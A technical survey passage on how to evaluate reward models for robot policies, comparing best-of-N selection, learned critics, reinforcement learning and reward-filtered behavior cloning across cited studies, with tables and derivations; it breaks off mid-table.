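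A reward model needs images of a plan's outcome to score the plan before the robot carries it out. Liang and colleagues generated these images with DreamZero, which produces future video and the matching actions. At each decision it produced six possible futures, each 1.6 seconds long, and the robot carried out the actions from the one that Robometer scored highest. Success in a cluttered scene rose from 20% to 70%, measured over 10 trials. Each decision took about 28 seconds of computing, nearly all of it to generate the video, so one attempt lasted about three minutes.

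Errors in the generated video can make good scores misleading. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by training the same kind of reward model on different inputs. Each model tried to pick the best of five short action sequences for each of 384 simulated starting states. A model given only the first image, the instruction and the actions succeeded 30% of the time. Adding generated video raised this to 33%, while adding video of the real execution instead raised it to 51%. A poor result with generated video may therefore have little to do with how well the reward model judges real rollouts.

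The proposed remedy is a second model that learns when high scores go with poor executions. The top candidate replaces a default one only if its score is at least 0.15 higher and the second model's risk estimate is low. In a test on 60 pools of recorded rollouts from a real robot, the method raised the number of clean completions among the selected rollouts from 35 (58%) to 42 (70%).

Testing selection during execution also takes more trials. Each value of N needs its own set, because choosing among 16 candidates leads the robot to different states than choosing among 4. The robot carries out only one candidate at each step, so the outcomes of the others stay unknown, and the curve for a perfect selector can be measured only in simulation.

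Selecting at each decision can also change behavior much more than selecting among finished rollouts, because KL divergence adds up over the decisions in a rollout. Picking the best of 8 at each of 50 decisions could move the policy by up to 50 × 1.2 = 60 nats, compared with 1.2 nats for picking the best of 8 finished rollouts.

### Accurate reward models under strong search

*Goodhart in the Planner* measures how reliable a learned reward remains when a simulated robot searches for high-scoring plans at every step. The planner starts from a policy that imitates recorded behavior and creates 256 noisy variations of its next 20 actions. It simulates and scores each variation, averages them with weights proportional to e^(score/λ), and executes the first action of the average. A λ of 3 gives a gentle search, while a λ of 0.01 puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan, which is almost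 best-of-256 selection.

The reward models learned from pairs of recorded segments, each labeled to show which segment was better. Their accuracy on held-out pairs ranged from 0.75 to 0.97. The table gives the average true return, where true return is the sum of the simulator's own rewards.

| Task and training labels | Imitation policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, true reward |
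|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

The most accurate reward model, trained on 300 human comparisons of drawer attempts, had the worst result. With it, hard search lowered the true return by 76% compared with the imitation policy, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The same search with the true reward improved on the imitation policy in every task except hopping, so most of the harm came from the learned rewards. On a window-opening task, however, search with learned rewards helped at every number of labels.

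The person who labeled the drawer attempts couldn't decide on 55 of the 300 pairs, and held-out accuracy covered only the decided ones. But the search compares many similar plans, so it depends on getting the close cases right. The robot opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when the experimenters put all 300 pairs in the correct order, but never when they did so for only the decided pairs.

The paper also tests plain best-of-N selection, with noisy copies of the imitation policy's next action as candidates. With a reward model trained on 500 pairs, selection at N = 16 hurt performance on both the drawer task and the plate task. On the plate task, the return was 375, compared with 878 for one noisy copy. Selection already hurt performance on that task at N = 4, so a curve that stopped at N = 2 would have missed the problem. Training the reward model on 2,000 pairs removed the harm on both tasks.

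A simple bound limits how much selection can mislead. Suppose selection picks candidate i with probability wᵢ/N, so random choice corresponds to wᵢ = 1 for every candidate. The distance moved is

s = √[(1/N) Σ (wᵢ − 1)²],

which is √(N − 1) when selection always picks the single best candidate. Let Δ be the true gain over random choice, Δ̂ the gain according to the reward model, and σₑ the standard deviation of the model's error across the candidates. Then

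|Δ̂ − Δ| ≤ σₑ s.

The apparent gain differs from the true gain by at most the spread of the error times the distance moved. An error that raises all scores equally has no spread, so it creates no gap.

For example, suppose the best of 16 candidates scores 0.3 above the average and the error has a standard deviation of 0.1. The scores can overstate the true gain by as much as 0.1 × √15 = 0.39, so the selected candidate could be worse than a random one. Choosing at random among the top four lowers this limit to 0.1 × √3 = 0.17. If those four score 0.2 above average, the true gain is at least 0.2 − 0.17 = 0.03. These are worst cases, and typical errors reduce the gain by less. But the worst-case error grows roughly with √N, while the highest of N normally distributed scores grows only with about √(2 log N), so increasing N eventually lowers the guaranteed gain.

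The reward model's error has to be measured on the candidates the policy produces. The drawer model trained on 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true return across the planner's plans. The hopping model's scores correlated weakly with true rewards on its labeled data (0.08) but much better with true returns across the planner's plans (0.66). Using half of the 500 drawer labels for the planner's own attempts raised the return under hard search from 504 to 834.

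All the tasks were simulated, the reward models were small networks, and most results average only 10 runs. The reward models mostly used exact positions instead of images. One that learned the drawer task from small camera images had nearly the same held-out accuracy (0.87), and a hard search using it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs. Large models such as Robometer may rank close candidates better or worse than these small networks.

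### Selection with a learned critic

Robots can also choose actions without generating video, by using a critic. A reward model scores what has happened. A critic, or Q-function, predicts the rewards that will follow if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues with its usual policy π:

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | first state s, first action a].

When the gripper is some distance from the drawer handle, two movements may produce equally little visible progress. A critic can still score one higher if similar movements have led to more successful grasps.

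Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, trained critics for a large pretrained policy on simulated household tasks, such as picking up a box or a ladle. The policy stayed fixed, and the robot carried out whichever of N sampled action sequences the critic valued most. On four tasks, success generally rose with N. Average success was highest at N = 32, the largest value tried, but only slightly higher than at 8 or 16. A decision took 146 milliseconds with one candidate and 233 with 8. With 32, it took about 3.5 times as long as with one.

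The opposite result in *Goodhart in the Planner* probably has several causes. The critic learned from rollouts collected in ten rounds on the tasks themselves, so later rounds could correct its earlier mistakes. With the same total data and training, using more rounds also gave better results than using one. The candidates were ordinary samples from a capable policy, while the planner's candidates contained added noise that already made them worse than the original action. The critic also learned from the simulated tasks' own rewards rather than from a learned reward model.

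Critics can also fail as N grows. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) trained a value function on previously recorded data and used it to choose actions for five existing robot policies, improving all five. But *RoboMonkey* (2025) reports that the errors of actions chosen by this value function began to grow again beyond 8 candidates. *RoboMonkey*'s own selection model kept working up to 64 candidates, with errors 21% smaller than those of the policy's default action. The comparison measured error as distance from a correct recorded action, but a robot can often succeed with a different movement.

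Using a critic to test a reward model adds a second possible source of error. If selection fails, either the rewards were wrong or the critic predicted them badly. An accurate critic also reproduces the reward model's mistakes. A critic trained on Robometer's scores for the drawer task could correctly predict a high score for reaching toward the wrong drawer.

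## Does a good best-of-N result carry over to reinforcement learning?

The largest direct comparisons between best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning come from language models. The language model is the policy, a prompt replaces the instruction and starting position, and a written answer replaces the rollout. An answer takes seconds to generate, and a program can often check it, so one team can test dozens of rewards.

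The mathematics of selection and policy updates carries over to robots, because it doesn't depend on what the policy produces. The measured correlations may not carry over, because a robot's reward model scores video, each of the robot's movements affects the next, and a robot study usually covers a few tasks instead of thousands of prompts.

### Seventeen rewards, used both ways

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured reward models' accuracy on 1,865 prompts, most of which required picking the one correct answer out of four. They then used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. Accuracy and average best-of-16 performance correlated at 0.87.

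The team also used PPO to train policies on 17 of its reward models. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the language model that wrote the candidate answers for best-of-16 selection. In the table below, the PPO scores are averages over nine sets of tasks and the best-of-16 scores are averages over seven, so the two columns are not on the same scale.

| Reward models | Accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
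|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 54.1 |
| Nine matched to the policy | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three made deliberately bad | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from another model | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The matched reward models came from the same Tulu family as the policy, and their training data included the kind of prompts used in PPO. The team made the deliberately bad reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the training data.

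Across all 17 rewards, the best-of-16 and PPO scores in the published results correlate at 0.85. Nearly all of this correlation comes from the three bad rewards, so it is weak support for using selection as a stand-in for training. Among the other 14, the correlation is about −0.5, because the three rewards with the best selection results produced the three worst policies. Among the nine matched rewards, it is close to zero (−0.1). Two of these had best-of-16 scores of 48.0 and 53.8, but their policies scored almost the same, 60.2 and 60.4.

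Best-of-16 selection would therefore have identified the two worst rewards, but it would have been a poor way to choose among the others. A team that picked the reward with the highest best-of-16 score would have gained 0.4 points from PPO, compared with 6.6 points for the best reward.

The nine matched rewards may look more alike than they are. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint for each reward across several training settings, so a run that peaked and then declined was scored at its peak. The scores are also close to 60.3, the score of a model trained on the same preference data with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Perhaps the data or the starting policy limited all of these runs.

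The drop with the three Llama-based rewards is harder to explain. They came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu. Weakening the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were trained from. In best-of-16 selection, all the candidates come from one policy, so a preference for another model's style has little effect. Reinforcement learning could gradually move the policy toward that style, but the team did not test this explanation.

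Robot reward models are often trained on data from other robots and tasks, and the policy usually comes from a separate project. The table's mismatched rows may therefore be a better guide for robotics than the matched ones.

Selection saves a lot of time. Each PPO run took two days on 16 GPUs, while running the accuracy benchmark on a reward model of average size took about eight minutes. But selection needs a policy that makes mistakes. Stronger language models gave too many correct answers to show differences between the rewards, and a robot policy that nearly always succeeds would cause the same problem.

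### The same ranking can train at different speeds

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores. If no scores are tied, the probability that output y wins is F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N, where F(y) is the share of the policy's outputs that score no higher than y and F⁻(y) is the share that score strictly lower. Changing the scores without changing their order changes neither share. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) uses this formula to study training data for reward models.

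A reward that ranks all outputs correctly always selects the best of the N candidates, so no other reward can do better at selection. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that such a reward can still train a policy very slowly. The reason lies in the policy gradient, the direction in which methods like PPO change the policy's parameters θ to raise the expected reward:

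∇E[r] = Σ r(τ) ∇π(τ) = E[r(τ) ∇log π(τ)].

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the average of ∇log π(τ) is zero. Subtracting the mean reward r̄ therefore changes nothing:

∇E[r] = E[(r(τ) − r̄) ∇log π(τ)].

Each rollout changes the parameters in proportion to the difference between its reward and the mean reward. If the policy's likely rollouts all score nearly the same, these changes are small, even if the reward ranks the rollouts perfectly. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the norm of the gradient is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times a factor that depends only on the policy.

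For example, suppose a robot policy succeeds in 20% of its rollouts. Reward A gives successes 0.9 and failures 0.1, while reward B gives them 0.52 and 0.48. In the simplest model, success and failure each have one parameter, and their probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of those parameters. A gradient step of size 1 raises the log-odds of success by 2p(1 − p)Δ, where p is the success rate and Δ is the gap between the rewards for success and failure.

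| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap Δ | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Success with best-of-8 selection | 83% | 83% |
| Success after one gradient step | 24.4% | 20.2% |
| Steps needed to reach 80% success | about 8 | about 160 |
| Best possible policy with a KL penalty of β = 0.2 | 93% | 23% |

The last row uses the exponential reweighting formula from the check on the initial policy's rollouts. Reward B is slower, and with a fixed KL penalty it also leads to a much worse final policy, because the penalty for moving far from the initial behavior would outweigh the small gain in reward.

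Multiplying reward B by 20 would remove the difference in this example. Some algorithms rescale rewards automatically, including the one in *GroundedDream*, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group of attempts. But if eight attempts all fail and score between 0.480 and 0.483, dividing by the standard deviation turns these meaningless differences into full-sized training signals. Razin and colleagues warn that rescaling also amplifies the noise in gradient estimates, and it didn't change the trends in their preliminary experiments. Multiplying all rewards by the same factor also can't fix a reward that varies widely between tasks but hardly at all between attempts at the same task.

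Their main theorem concerns V, the variance of the rewards across the initial policy's outputs for a prompt, averaged over prompts. As V shrinks, the time needed to raise the expected reward, whether learned or true, by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3). The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small as well as the initial gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

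A second theorem shows that, for any initial policy in a simplified setting, there is a perfectly accurate reward that trains the policy arbitrarily slowly and an almost completely inaccurate one that trains it fast. The inaccurate reward works because it scores one good output far above everything else. The theorems cover policies that choose among discrete outputs. Many robot policies generate continuous movements, and for them the gradient formula gives reason to expect the same problem but doesn't prove it.

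### Training with a perfect but flat reward

Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used scores from ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models that differed in how many of their training comparisons came from the policy's own answers. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the differences between the true reward's scores while keeping their order. They set all of these rewards to a common overall scale. The table leaves out two of the five trained models, whose values mostly fall between those shown.

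| Reward | Accuracy, policy's own answers | Accuracy, other answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained half on the policy's answers | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on other answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True reward, squeezed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. This advantage disappears with enough training, because the learned rewards level off sooner and can start to lower the true reward.

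After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on other answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the team designed to be accurate but low-variance, so accuracy would probably be a better predictor among ordinary reward models. Still, differences in variance may help explain why rewards of similar accuracy led to different policies in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024).

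High variance doesn't guarantee a good reward model either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the best reward model depended on the initial policy. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with that model increased its own reward the most but didn't produce the highest true reward, because the model was inaccurate.

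A robotics laboratory can measure the spread without running new rollouts, since those used for best-of-N selection are already scored. The useful quantity is the gap Δ between the mean scores of successes and failures from the same starting position, relative to the scale that the training algorithm will use. Under weak optimization, the reweighting formula predicts that the success rate will rise by p(1 − p)Δ/β.

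### Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) is the usual reference for comparing best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning. Its experiments replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, which labeled the data used to train other, usually much smaller, reward models. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against the trained models often led to overoptimization, but larger reward models and more training data reduced it.

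The study used KL divergence from the initial policy to put the two methods on a common axis, and found a similar relationship between learned and gold scores for both. For best-of-N selection, the gold score roughly followed

R(x) = x(a − bx), with x = √KL,

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. This curve peaks at x = a/(2b) and then declines.

Policies with equal KL divergence can still behave differently. For the earlier three-outcome example, in which successes score 0.6 and wrong-object failures score 0.7, the table compares best-of-8 selection with the ideal result of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The penalty is set so that all three rows have a divergence of 1.02 nats.

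| | Success | Wrong-object failure | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, wrong object scores 0.70 or 0.61 | 56% | 34% | 10% |
| Reinforcement learning, wrong object scores 0.70 | 62% | 29% | 9% |
| Reinforcement learning, wrong object scores 0.61 | 73% | 19% | 8% |

Lowering the score of a wrong-object failure from 0.70 to 0.61 does not change which rollout best-of-N selects, but it raises the success rate under reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points. A poor best-of-N curve can therefore underestimate how well a reward would work in reinforcement learning when bad rollouts score only slightly higher than good ones.

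### Measuring overoptimization from the whole curve

More encouraging evidence for best-of-N selection comes from Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They tested 14 reward models on 500 math problems with up to 1,024 answers per problem. At N = 1,024, the KL divergence is 5.93 nats. For each reward model, they fitted one curve g(x) to the learned reward of the selected answers and another, f(x), to their true reward. The degree of overoptimization is the area between the curves divided by the area under the true one:

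γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx.

If the two curves coincide, γ is 0. If the area between them is half the area under the true curve, γ is 0.5.

The team then trained two language models with PPO, one with 10 of the rewards and the other with 9. The degree of overoptimization predicted the results with an r² above 0.7, or a correlation above about 0.84 in magnitude. Existing accuracy benchmarks were much worse predictors.

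This seems to conflict with the flat results in *RewardBench 2*, but differences between the studies could explain why. Kim and colleagues used the full curve and tested only math. Their rewards came from many developers and ranged from a chat model with 1.4 billion parameters to models trained to check each step of a solution. A high correlation is easier to get when rewards vary widely in quality, as the three bad rewards in *RewardBench 2* show.

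Measuring the full curve on a robot is also impractical. The curve took more than 500,000 answers per reward model, and that many 48-second rollouts would take one arm over nine months, not counting resets. A bank of a few hundred robot rollouts covers only the beginning of the curve, where overoptimization may not have started.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a test that takes less compute, comparing 16 ways of building an accuracy benchmark. The best designs predicted PPO results with an r² above 0.83. One design matched γ more closely, with an r² near 0.9, but its r² for PPO was only 0.74, so the design that best matched the best-of-N curve was not the best predictor of training results.

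The scoring rule mattered too. When a reward model got credit only for ranking the correct answer above every wrong one, its score predicted selection results well but PPO results less well. A single overrated answer can ruin a selection but has less effect on a training update, which averages over many answers. A robotics laboratory could therefore report both a reward model's best-of-N curve and the share of success–failure pairs it orders correctly.

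### Cheap tests checked against trained models

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared tests that take little compute with human opinions of trained models. They used a language model to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, then ranked the answers with each of nine reward models. For each prompt and reward model, they took the top-ranked answer as preferred and drew a rejected answer from the rest of the ranking. They then used DPO to train one policy per reward model on these pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

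The trained models' scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the initial model, and each had a 95% interval of about ±10. Four of the nine rewards therefore brought no measurable improvement. The best predictor of these scores was a reward's accuracy on individual human preferences, measured on 16,038 earlier comparisons, with a correlation of 0.77. Because there were only nine trained models, the 95% interval for that correlation is wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

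The team also drew best-of-N curves up to N = 32. The curve's peak, endpoint and distance from a perfect selector all predicted the votes worse than plain accuracy or AUROC on the same answers. Larger reward models were not reliably better. InternLM2's 20-billion-parameter version was slightly more accurate than the 7-billion-parameter one on answers with a verifiable solution (63% versus 60%), but its policy scored 1173, while the smaller model's policy scored 1204.

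These results are limited evidence about online reinforcement learning, because every training pair in this experiment came from the initial model and the reward models never scored answers from the updated policy. Frick and colleagues note that best-of-N measures may be more useful for methods with a higher risk of overoptimization.

A benchmark closer to the task can also better predict how a trained policy will perform. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the same Tulu model with 17 rewards, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Accuracy on their benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60% of the variation in the policies' results on cultural tasks, while accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10%. The cultural benchmark also predicted best-of-16 results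 for 20 rewards. This is a reason for a robotics laboratory to build its bank from rollouts of the task it plans to train on, even if a public collection is much larger.

### What selection leaves out

Besides ignoring the reward's scale, selection can't find behavior that the policy never produces. If a policy succeeds once in 1,000 rollouts, a set of 16 contains a success only 1.6% of the time, so even a perfect reward can't select a success more often than that. But reinforcement learning can build on partial progress. A reward that gives better grasps higher scores may make good grasps more frequent, which makes full success more likely.

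Reinforcement learning still needs a starting policy that sometimes produces good outputs. In the theorem on fast training with an inaccurate reward, the bound on training time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good output. A low perfect-selector curve therefore suggests a problem with the policy rather than the reward.

Best-of-N selection also draws every candidate from the initial policy, however large N is, so it doesn't test the reward model on the rollouts that training would produce. In the corn task of Liang and colleagues, a bank of rollouts from the initial policy could have revealed the false successes near the pot, but it would have been less useful for judging how RoboReward scores the drops into the dish rack that came later in training.

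### The missing robot experiment

None of the robot studies above measured best-of-N curves for many rewards on one initial policy and then fully trained that policy with each reward. Luo and colleagues came closest with their trained selector, but the selector mainly reweights existing behavior, so it omits much of the difference between reinforcement learning and selection.

Researchers could run the comparison in a simulator. Training with 12 rewards, three seeds per reward and 5,040 rollouts per run would require about 181,000 rollouts, which would take about 2,400 hours on a real arm. For best-of-N selection, all the rewards could share one bank of 320 rollouts.

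Most of the rewards should be plausible candidates. The laboratory should also record the score gap between successes and failures, and evaluate every policy at the same point in training instead of at its best checkpoint. It could then test whether the best-of-N curve predicts anything about the trained policy that the score gap and pairwise accuracy don't.

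## What does reward-filtered behavior cloning show about a reward?

Best-of-N selection shows which rollouts a reward model scores highest, but it doesn't train a policy on them. In reward-filtered behavior cloning, a laboratory uses the reward model to score a fixed pool of recorded rollouts, trains a new policy to imitate the high-scoring ones, and measures that policy's true success.

### From scores to training weights

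Behavior cloning adjusts a policy's parameters θ to make the recorded actions more probable. With a weight wᵢ on each sample, training maximizes

J(θ) = Σ wᵢ log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where oᵢ is an observation from the pool and aᵢ is the action the robot took next. Plain behavior cloning sets every weight to 1. Policies that turn noise into actions use a different loss in place of the log-probability, but the weights work the same way. One of these is π₀.₅, a large pretrained policy that most of the experiments below start from.

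A whole-rollout filter gives every sample in a rollout a weight of 1 if the rollout's score passes a threshold or ranks in a fixed top share of the pool, and 0 otherwise. The top-share rule is better for comparing reward models, because each model's filter then keeps the same number of rollouts.

A segment filter decides separately for each moment, so it can keep the useful parts of a failed rollout. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, describe one that uses gains in progress. Their reward model, RynnValue, predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete, and fewer seconds count as more progress. From the progress pₜ at each step, the filter computes the discounted gain over the next 50 steps,

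Aₜ = Σ 0.98ᵏ (pₜ₊ₖ₊₁ − pₜ₊ₖ), for k = 0 to 49,

and keeps only the steps where Aₜ is above zero. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer halfway open in 20 steps and bumps it shut in the next 20. At the start of the pull, the gain comes sooner than the equally large loss, so Aₜ is positive and the filter keeps that step. Ten steps later, only half of the gain still lies ahead but all of the loss does. The filter drops everything from there until the drawer is shut.

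Weighted imitation keeps the whole pool but gives better actions more weight. Huang and colleagues do this with Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), which learns a critic Q(o, a) from the recorded data, along with a reference value V(o) for each observation. Each sample's weight is

w = min(e^{10(Q − V)}, 100).

An action whose Q is 0.1 above V gets a weight of 2.7, and the weight is capped at 100 once Q is more than 0.46 above V.

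All three methods reweight existing data. If a policy could imitate perfectly, a whole-rollout filter would change a rollout's probability from π₀(τ) to π₀(τ)w(τ)/Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Reinforcement learning also collects rollouts from the changed policy, scores them and changes the policy again.

### How many of the kept rollouts are successes?

Suppose a success detector recognizes 90% of successes and accepts 10% of failures, and a laboratory uses it to filter 1,000 rollouts.

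| Successes in the pool | Successes kept | Failures kept | Share of successes among kept rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 32% |

In both pools, filtering multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by 90/10 = 9. A policy that reproduced the kept rollouts perfectly would succeed 69% or 32% of the time, depending on the pool. These rates match the ceilings for best-of-N selection with the same detector, because both methods end up with a random accepted rollout. The 32% rate is still more than six times the original rate in that pool, so a policy can improve a lot while imitating mostly failures.

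Successes make up a smaller share of the training samples than of the kept rollouts, because failed attempts tend to last longer. If successes take 20 seconds and failures run to a 48-second limit, the 180 kept successes provide 60 minutes of data and the 80 kept failures provide 64. A laboratory can correct for this by giving every rollout the same total weight.

Now suppose the laboratory collects 1,000 new rollouts with the 69% policy and filters again. If the detector's errors are random, it still accepts 10% of the failures, and the share of successes among the kept rollouts rises to 95%. If instead the failures it accepted in the first round were all of one kind, such as opening the wrong drawer, then the new policy's failures are all of that kind too. The detector accepts every one of them, and the share of successes stays at about 67%. The first round gives 69% in both cases, so a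 single round of filtering can't show which kind of error the detector makes, and the difference matters for reinforcement learning because it goes through many such rounds.

### Controls for a fair test

A policy trained on reward-filtered samples can outperform the initial policy for reasons unrelated to the reward. It has trained for longer, and training on any samples from the pool might have helped. A fair comparison of rewards uses the same pool, initial policy, number of kept samples and number of training steps.

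The test needs three more policies for comparison. One trains on a random selection of the same size, to show how much the scores contribute. Another trains on the unfiltered pool, to show whether discarding data helped. A third trains only on true successes, to show what a perfect success detector would achieve. If the random selection leads to 30% success, the reward's selection to 45% and the true successes to 50%, the scores captured three-quarters of the possible gain over random selection.

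In the pool with 5% successes, the true-success filter can keep at most 50 rollouts, while the detector accepts 140. To keep the number of samples equal, the laboratory would have to cut the detector's selection to 50.

Scoring the pool takes no robot time, but evaluating the policies does. With 20 trials per policy, the three controls take 60 trials and each reward adds 20, so comparing five rewards takes 160. Online training does not always require far more. Huang and colleagues trained policies online with only 60 rollouts per task, which took about an hour and a half. Training on five rewards this way, with 20 evaluation trials each, would take 400 rollouts. Their weighted imitation needed no new rollouts for training but took about 16 hours per task on two GPUs.

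### Finding task data in unlabeled recordings

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to choose training data from recordings, unlabeled by task, of a two-armed robot doing many different things. For each instruction, every method picked 100 short segments, and the team fine-tuned π₀.₅ on them. Robometer ranked the segments either by comparing them in pairs or by how steadily its predicted progress rose. The team compared it with RoboReward, the general image-and-text matching model SigLIP, and STRAP, a method for retrieving robot segments.

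The team trained policies for two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer. Policies trained on the segments Robometer found succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative method's segments. The other methods also found many segments of the right task, but Liang and colleagues report that more of these were failed or clumsy attempts. Recognizing the task was therefore not enough to choose good training data.

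This design isolates the selection method, since the pool, the number of segments and the base policy stayed the same. It doesn't completely isolate the reward model, because the selection method also includes the rule that turns scores into a ranking, and only Robometer can compare two segments directly. The ratio also omits the absolute level, so a factor of 4.5 could mean an improvement from 10% to 45% or from 20% to 90%. A policy trained on hand-picked successes would help to show how much room for improvement remained.

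### The same rollouts under two rewards

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) scored one pool of real rollouts with two versions of a VLM, using the same prompts for both. One was Qwen3-VL as released, and the other was LRM, the same model fine-tuned to estimate progress from video frames.

For each of four tasks, the initial policy produced 60 rollouts. Each rollout's score was the average of its three highest progress estimates, taken from up to ten frames. The team included high-scoring rollouts in the training data several times, cut off others with fairly high progress shortly after their peak, and discarded the lowest-scoring ones. They tested each resulting policy in 60 trials.

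| Task | Initial policy | Filtered with Qwen3-VL | Filtered with LRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Pull tissue from box | 8% | 95% | 88% |
| Average | 34% | 48% | 65% |

The comparison between the two rewards is fairly well controlled, although each may have kept a different amount of data. On the drawer task, training on the rollouts Qwen3-VL selected made the policy much worse, while training on LRM's selection from the same pool improved it. The pool was therefore good enough to improve the policy, and the decline came from Qwen3-VL's scores. LRM's advantage is clear on the drawer and can tasks, but the differences on the other two tasks are small enough to be due to chance.

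The improvement over the initial policy is harder to attribute to the rewards, because the experiment did not include training on randomly selected rollouts, all rollouts, or only the true successes. On the tissue task, success rose from 8% to around 90% with both rewards. If about 8% of the pool's rollouts succeeded, the pool contained only five successes, and 45% of the rollouts selected by a detector with the error rates above would have been successes. Both models may have picked the right rollouts, or more training on almost any of these rollouts may have helped.

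### Filtering demonstrations by progress

Huang and colleagues used RynnValue's progress scores in their segment filter, applied it to demonstrations of four tasks, and trained one policy on all four. Average success rose from 35.0% without the filter to 42.5% with it. But success at putting a box in a drawer and closing it fell from 40% to 0%, so average success on the other three tasks must have risen from about 33% to 57%.

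This result comes from comparing filtering with no filtering, so it reflects both the quality of the scores and the effects of the filtering rule. The study's design also includes a better test of the scores, which replaces RynnValue's progress with Robometer's success scores and leaves every filtering and training setting unchanged. The text gives no result for this comparison. The amount of data can still differ between the two rewards, because the rule keeps every step with a positive gain. A laboratory repeating this comparison should keep the same top share of steps under both rewards.

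### Filtering imagined rollouts

A video simulator can provide a larger pool of rollouts than a robot. *GE-Sim 2.0* generates 25 frames of video from a policy's actions in 2.3 seconds on one GPU. Its success detector then scores the rollouts, and a policy can imitate the accepted ones. The detector predicts only success, not progress, because recordings of real robots contain detours and retries that make progress labels unreliable. Training policies on the simulator's rollouts and rewards improved their performance on real robots.

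Such an improvement can't be credited to the reward alone, because the policy also learns from new video, which may be wrong about what the actions would do. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the video model matters by comparing two of them with the same filters on a simulated task of emptying a bin. Each model generated 3,000 rollouts per round. In the first round, the filters accepted 553 from one model and 452 from the other. After two rounds, the policy's success rate had risen from 52% to 65% with the first model and to 57% with the second.

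The same team found larger differences on real robots. In a box-packing task, success rose from 40% to 60% with the first video model and stayed at 40% with the second. A laboratory that tested only the second model could easily have concluded that the filters were at fault. A laboratory comparing rewards should generate one set of imagined rollouts, filter that same set with each reward, and include a random selection from it.

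### Do the rankings carry over to online training?

Three of these teams also trained policies online with the same rewards. Huang and colleagues provide the closest comparison because they used the same four tasks for both methods. The first group of results below comes from weighted imitation with IQL, and the second from online reinforcement learning with DSRL. Each success rate is based on 20 trials.

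| Reward | Bread into basket | Steak onto plate | Box into drawer | Two-armed box transfer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: no weights | 70% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 23.8% |
| Imitation: success labels only | 70% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Imitation: labels and Robometer | 80% | 80% | 50% | 45% | 63.8% |
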